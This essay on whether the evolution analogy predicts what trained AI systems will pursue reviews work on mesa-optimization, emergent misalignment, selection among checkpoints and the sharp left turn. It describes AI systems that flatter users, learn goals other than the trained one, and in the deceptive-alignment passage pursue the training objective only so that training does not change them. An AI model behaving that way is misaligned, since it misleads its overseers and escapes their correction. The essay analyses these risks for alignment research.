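Several experiments could show which of these accounts applies in a given case. Each changes one part of the training or the trained system and keeps the rest fixed.

| Change | What the result could reveal |
|---|---|
| Score the steps of an answer separately | Whether a step had become common only because it accompanied useful ones |
| Remove a circuit early and continue training | Whether its presence was holding other circuits back |
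| Remove a circuit after training | What the finished network uses it for |
| Change the prompts but keep the same training answers | Whether the effects elsewhere depend on the context of those answers |
| Offer reward and task completion separately | Whether the system pursues the reward or the task |

Removing a circuit after training shows how much the trained network depends on it, but testing whether the network could have learned to work without it requires removing it early. In the invented network with two routes, deleting the first route after training would cut the output from 1 to 0.2. If the first route had been missing from the start, the second would have grown to 1, so the drop to 0.2 doesn't show that the second route could never do the job alone.

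The accounts can all be true of a single update, which can both favour a correct answer and strengthen a circuit. A program scores some answers and changes the parameters. The change strengthens some circuits, which alters the policy, and if the altered behaviour fits a recognisable character, we can describe it as a change of persona.

Explanations in terms of circuits and personas compete when they predict what the model will do in new situations. If training on insecure code strengthened only a circuit for inserting security flaws, the model's conversation about other subjects should stay the same, whereas strengthening a malicious persona should change that conversation too. The experiments on emergent misalignment support the second prediction. A full account of the circuits would have to include the persona's effects, just as a genic account of the house mice has to include the extinction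 of groups.

### Selection among models

Models also form a literal population. Developers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, test them, and release the ones they prefer or continue training from them. Users then choose between released products, and companies may withdraw those that few people use. Differences between models therefore affect how long they last and whether developers build on them.

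Suppose three checkpoints flatter users in 10%, 12% and 20% of conversations, an average of 14%. Test users prefer the third, so the developer builds the next version from it. Selection among checkpoints has raised the average by six percentage points, even if every update within the training runs penalised flattery. Such selection can oppose gradient descent, much as selection between groups can oppose selection within them.

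Inheritance between models is less reliable than inheritance in most organisms. A new version that starts from old parameters inherits a great deal. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones, and models learn about earlier chatbots from text on the internet. Marks and colleagues think such text already influences the personas of current assistants. But developers can change the design, the data and the training method between versions, so a successor with the same name may share little else with its predecessor.

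Later training can also remove inherited differences. In the experiments on stable training, Zheng, Lin and colleagues prepared three versions of a model, each using outputs from a different model made by Alibaba, DeepSeek or OpenAI. After long reinforcement learning, all three versions reached similar benchmark scores. This is evidence that an early advantage in performance can disappear, but not that a model loses every trait it got from its teacher. A stylistic habit that didn't affect the reward could have survived.

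Selection is easier to identify among checkpoints than among personas or circuits, because a company can record which versions it tested, copied and dropped. The company could measure the effect of its choices by also continuing training from randomly chosen checkpoints and comparing their successors with the successors of the checkpoints it preferred.

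## Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

People who compare training with evolution usually mean gradient descent, not a company's choice between checkpoints, and they want to predict what a trained system will pursue. They argue that natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, yet people came to want many other things and often use contraception. A system trained towards some target may likewise come to want something else.

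### The inference from human evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) states the argument most precisely. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A person who compares possible designs for a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap is not, even though it keeps water in the bottle. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. The network it produces might be one too, for example if it compares plans by their predicted results. In that case, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The training score is the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever the network uses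 to compare its own plans.

An agent can learn a different objective from the one it is rewarded for without affecting its score in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Over 1,000 mazes, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things can both earn 1,000 rewards. If later mazes have blue doors and red objects elsewhere, the first agent still goes to the doors, but the second goes to the red objects, even though it may be just as good at finding its way.

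In the evolutionary analogy for mesa-optimization, natural selection is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. People make plans, but rarely to increase the frequency of their genes. Hubinger and colleagues call this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. A single case can show that a mismatch between the two optimizers' goals is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect one.

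Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their core claim as saying that knowing a mind came from natural selection or training tells us little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily, but people later invented fast food and Oreos. The difference between what people pursued and what helped them was small until technology gave them new options.

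The argument is most convincing when it uses humans to illustrate a general mechanism and doesn't rely on their being typical. A trainer can score only the behaviour that occurs in training, and many goals can produce the same behaviour there. A more capable system will later have more ways to pursue whichever goal it ended up with. But Yudkowsky and Soares also need that goal to be far from the intended one. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that they barely justify the claim that this will happen however developers train the system. If the human case has to support that claim, the argument depends heavily on how closely human evolution resembles training.

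The choice of target also matters. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but accepts that the argument can be restated by comparing evolution to a loss function. The restated argument is that humans don't want to minimise evolution's loss, so AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. This is less alarming than it sounds, because developers want a chatbot to give honest answers, and it could value honesty without caring about its loss, just as parents can love their children without caring about gene frequencies.

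### Two ways to match evolution with training

A human mind results from natural selection over many generations and from learning within one life, and gradient descent could correspond to either. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, begins with the usual comparison. In a system that learns to play Pac-Man, an inner algorithm chooses the moves, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve it. In human evolution, the brain was the inner algorithm and natural selection was the outer one.

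Byrnes rejects this comparison as a guide to how people will build advanced AI. The brain is a learning system, and a newborn has few of an adult's skills or ambitions. In the rival comparison, natural selection corresponds to the engineers' choice of an architecture (the network's general layout) and a learning rule.

| | Evolution as training | Evolution as design |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The choice of architecture, learning rule and reward |
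| The genome | The network's parameters | The training program |
| Learning within a life | Learning from a prompt during use | Gradient descent |
| The training target | Genetic fitness | Innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar |

A taste for ice cream counts as a training failure if training is compared to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who want ice cream. If training is compared to learning within a life, the reward was the pleasure of sugar and fat. A child who tries ice cream and wants more has then learned what the reward reinforced, so any fault lies in the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the training score and the network's own objective the inner alignment problem, and the gap between the score and the programmers' intentions the outer alignment problem. Comparing training to learning within a life therefore turns the most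 famous example of inner misalignment into an example of outer misalignment.

This is only partly reassuring, because learning within a life also produces goals that differ from reward. Someone may refuse heroin because they expect to enjoy it too much, or save money for their grandchildren to inherit. Turner made the same point about reward in reinforcement learning. Both mappings support the conclusion that a trained system may not want the score itself, but they differ on how far its goals are likely to be from the things that produced the score. People mostly come to want things that rewarded them, or things connected with those, so on the design mapping we should expect a trained network's goals to be similarly related to its rewards.

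Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also defends the design mapping. In the usual account, evolution trained people in the ancestral environment, and their behaviour departed from the target in the modern one. Pope instead compares ancient and modern humans to two training runs that start from the same program but use different data, because modern humans have never learned anything in the ancestral environment. The difference between them would then show how training data affects the result, and would not be evidence of how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

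A defender of the first mapping can reply that the genome did pass from the old environment into the new one. A forager who first tasted ice cream as an adult would probably like it at once, because the innate response to sugar is older than ice cream. That response is a product of past selection having new effects in a new situation. Pope's account works better for desires that take years to learn, such as the ambition to become a lawyer.

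The choice between these mappings is partly empirical. People who agree about what happened to humans can still make different predictions about networks, depending on which process they think training resembles. By contrast, the group and individual descriptions of altruists express the same facts in different terms.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues for the first mapping on the grounds that gradient descent is unlike human learning. Deep learning has separate phases for training and use, while people learn as they act. Models also need far more text. Developers train large models on trillions of words, while someone who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 146 million by the age of twenty. And because a trained model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, the first mapping includes a counterpart to learning within a lifetime. These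 similarities between gradient descent and evolution are real, but they concern the amount and timing of learning, and don't show that gradient descent affects a network's goals as indirectly as natural selection affected ours.

A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes the simpler objection that engineers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is good evidence that training works in familiar conditions and many similar ones. It is weaker evidence about the goals behind the behaviour, since both agents in the mazes would have satisfied an engineer until the doors changed colour.

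*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* discusses several other predictions by which we could judge the evolution comparison. Both processes can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, which might suggest occasionally raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One participant objects that, as far as they know, learning rates that rise and fall do not outperform ones that only decrease. A resemblance can also mislead when the causes differ. Another proposed parallel links grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has learned its training examples, with punctuated equilibrium, in which species change in short bursts between long periods of stability. The same participant replies that the causes differ, because the bursts in evolution come from changes in the conditions that species face.

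### A small genome and many parameters

The difference between evolution and machine learning that matters most for goals is how directly each process shapes the resulting mind. Evolution changes the genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters in humans and can hold about 6.2 billion bits. The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion connections, so even if all our DNA described the brain, it would contain only about one bit for every 16,000 connections. The genome can specify a brain's general layout and some innate responses, but most of the detailed wiring has to come from development and learning.

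Unlike evolution, gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. In a comment, Pope distinguishes such white-box methods, which use the system's internal workings to calculate changes, from black-box methods, which do not. He argues that white-box methods give better control over the result, even if the people using them don't understand the network.

Natural selection could hardly have made people want to spread their genes, because our ancestors had no concept of a gene. A language model has already learned concepts such as honesty from text before developers begin to train its behaviour as an assistant, so the developers may be able to strengthen dispositions that involve those concepts. This difference weakens the inference from humans to AI. But direct access to the parameters does not help when two goals earn the same score. If an agent already earns every available reward by looking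 for red things, training cannot raise its score by making it look for doors instead.

### Rivals and recombination

*The Selfish Machine* considers why alien life might share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Natural selection works through ruthless competition within a population and favours cooperation only under specific conditions, so these vices could be common wherever it operates. This suggests that AI might share them too, but optimists about AI reply that the analogy with evolution breaks down here.

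The optimists seem right about ordinary gradient descent. A network in training has no rivals to displace, so it cannot become selfish in the way that competing organisms do. It might still learn selfish behaviour from human writing or from tasks that reward it, and competition between released models could favour systems that make users dependent on them. The problem of the red doors remains, because it arises even for a single network.

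Because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, selection tends to favour genes that work well with many different genes. A network's parameters stay together throughout training and can become highly dependent on each other. We therefore have less reason to expect a network to consist of parts that work well separately, but we can infer little about its goals from this.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

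Some critics reject the premise that evolution selected people for genetic fitness. They argue that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself such a trait. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) defends this view for four definitions of fitness, including Darwinian and inclusive fitness, and uses it to explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

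Suppose a breeder has 60 pale moths and 40 dark ones, and offspring have the same colour as their parents. She breeds from all the pale moths but only half of the dark ones, and each moth she breeds from leaves 10 offspring. Pale moths then have an average fitness of 10 and dark moths 5, and the pale share rises from 60% to 75%. If she later prefers dark moths, they will have the higher fitness. She would be breeding first for paleness and then for darkness, not for fitness, which measures how strongly she favours each colour.

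In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler describes a related division between philosophers who define selection by differences in fitness and those who define it by a causal relation between a trait and reproduction. On the second definition, we can say that selection favoured a liking for sweet food, sexual desire and affection for children. People still have all of these, so the human case starts to look like evidence that minds keep the goals they were selected to have.

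Nobody chooses the colour of wild moths in advance. Dark moths spread on sooty trees and pale ones on clean trees because more of them survive and reproduce, so fitness is more plausibly the target in the wild than in selective breeding. Requirements can also change in machine learning. A program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself may win early on with a trick that later copies can defeat. Training will then discourage the trick, although the reward for winning has stayed the same.

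The critics' point about fitness also applies to the loss, since an agent in the mazes learns to approach doors or red things, not to have a low loss. So this argument separates training from evolution less clearly than it first seems to. The remaining difference is that developers can reward the same behaviour in every batch, while changes in climate, predators and rivals kept altering what helped our ancestors. A steady target makes a system more likely to learn the rewarded behaviour reliably, but it doesn't help to distinguish two goals that always earn the same reward.

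### Designers who look ahead

*Optimisation selective versus predictive* points out that natural selection and gradient descent both work locally, with little or no foresight. But the people who supervise gradient descent can anticipate problems. A developer who suspected that an agent was looking for red things could add 50 mazes with blue doors and red decoys. An agent that looks for doors could then earn 1,050 rewards, while one that looks for red things would still earn only 1,000, so training would favour the first. Nothing in evolution could introduce contraceptives ten thousand generations early to favour people who wanted children for their own sake.

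This is a good reason to expect fewer ordinary mismatches, although developers can test only the cases they think of, such as the blue doors. Testing helps less with what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Such a system might also go to the blue doors, because doing so would keep training from changing it. Human evolution has no close parallel, because our ancestors did not know what selection favoured and so could not have adjusted their behaviour to influence it.

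### Learning that dies with the learner

People also use human history to predict how quickly AI will improve. Human technology advanced very slowly for most of our species' existence and then very fast. Some expect AI to make a similar leap, called the "sharp left turn", and the methods for controlling it to fall behind.

Pope attributes the leap in human capabilities to culture, which preserves part of what each generation learns. In most animals, Pope argues, what a generation learns disappears when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the species. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

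Gradient descent has no such waste to eliminate, because each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Pope argues that developers could repeat the human leap for the same reasons only if they built an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, gave it roughly billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He considers this a bad plan even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

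Critics reply that many animals already pass on information without genes, through imitation, teaching or the structures they build, so the barrier that human culture removed may not have been complete. AI systems could also acquire something like culture, for example if agents leave notes for later agents. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects a less abrupt change than the one humans went through. His argument is strongest against expecting AI to make a leap merely because humans did, and is less relevant to whether a trained system will have the intended goals.

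### Whether humans are a case of failure

The inference about goals assumes that humans failed by evolution's measure, which some writers deny. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by that measure, because it produced billions of people. It adds that if intelligent species commonly stopped pursuing what selection favoured, we would expect to find the remains of other species that developed technology and then died out, but we find none.

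The missing ruins are weak evidence. As far as we know, only one lineage on Earth has built cities, so there have been almost no opportunities to observe failures. The number of people alive is better evidence, but it doesn't establish what will happen next. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in many rich countries. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before, without migration.

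It is also unclear whether falling birth rates reflect a change in people's goals. Foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. Most people today still want children, and they may be weighing the same desires as their ancestors in different circumstances. But hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. Few eligible men donate sperm, although it would spread their genes with little effort.

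Both sides can be right because they mean different things by "failure". Human behaviour has spread human genes very successfully so far, and human desires do not aim at that result. For AI, the second fact matters more when a system gets new options, because a system that has been useful without aiming to be might stop being useful. But human history doesn't show that such a change must be sudden or complete.

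### Evolving networks that learn

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) bred neural networks for their success after training. In each generation, they trained every network briefly by gradient descent and scored the trained versions. They then made the next generation by adding small random changes to the parameters that the best networks had before training. As in Hinton and Nowlan's model, the offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

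One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained only by gradient descent or only by a genetic algorithm reached the maximum every time. After 2,000 generations, the networks bred for learning balanced the pole for an average of 5.3 steps, about the same as untrained networks. But when Midler and Vazquez gave the networks bred for learning random positions and speeds, their responses were distributed much like those of the successful networks from the genetic algorithm. They also pushed in the same direction as successful networks more often than expected by chance.

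In another task, networks learned facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Networks trained by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm first separated broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds and fish. The networks bred for learning separated all the levels at once. Over 4,000 generations of breeding, they did not improve at the task itself, but the average number of passes through the examples they needed to reach the required accuracy fell from 1,597 to 148.

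If every generation had 100 networks, each trained for 100 passes, breeding for this speed took 40 million passes to save about 1,450. That trade-off could make sense for a species, whose members all benefit from their ancestors' selection, but it supports Pope's claim that AI developers have little reason to copy evolution's division of effort.

The journal *eLife*, which published the preprint with reviews in August 2026, called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that receive repeated training and random changes without selection, to measure how much selection contributed. Another wrote that very similar methods already existed, and suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings. For instance, the bred networks had only 100 passes of training in each generation, fewer than the 148 they eventually needed.

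The results show that a process can appear to achieve nothing at a task while making networks much quicker to learn it. Under the design mapping, we would expect the same of evolution. But the networks inherited all their starting parameters, so the experiment did not test the effect of a small genome. It also did not test whether the networks' goals would carry over to a new situation, because the networks evolved and trained on the same task.

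### From machine learning back to biology

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, uses the first mapping in the opposite direction, to make predictions about organisms. He treats the connections that regulate genes as parameters, past environments as training data and new environments as tests. For example, an animal that recognises snakes in general will be better prepared for a new species of snake than one that recognises only the exact outline of a rattlesnake.

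Large networks often predict new cases better than smaller ones that have just enough parameters to fit the data, although statisticians used to expect systems with too many parameters to memorise their data. Suppose three measurements should lie on a straight line but contain small errors. A curve with three parameters can pass through all of them exactly, but may bend sharply to do so. A curve with a hundred parameters can pass through them in countless ways, some of them almost straight. Large networks predict well partly because gradient descent tends to find the smooth solutions among the many that fit. Researchers call the pattern double descent because the error on new cases first falls as a system grows, then rises, and then falls again.

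Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation will have more general solutions to the problems they face. Yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single-celled ones. Older regulatory circuits should also generalise better than recent ones, because double descent can occur over the course of learning as well. The paper contains no new data, and the comparisons would be hard to interpret because yeast and bacteria differ in much more than the number of regulatory connections. It is also uncertain whether mutation and selection favour smooth solutions, as gradient descent does, because evolution matches gradient descent only under idealised conditions.

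If Frank is right, natural selection and gradient descent share a tendency to find general solutions in large systems. That would make it less surprising when a trained network performs well in new situations, but we would still not know which goal the network had learned. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" are both simple, general rules, and an agent could learn either and follow it skilfully in a maze it had never seen.
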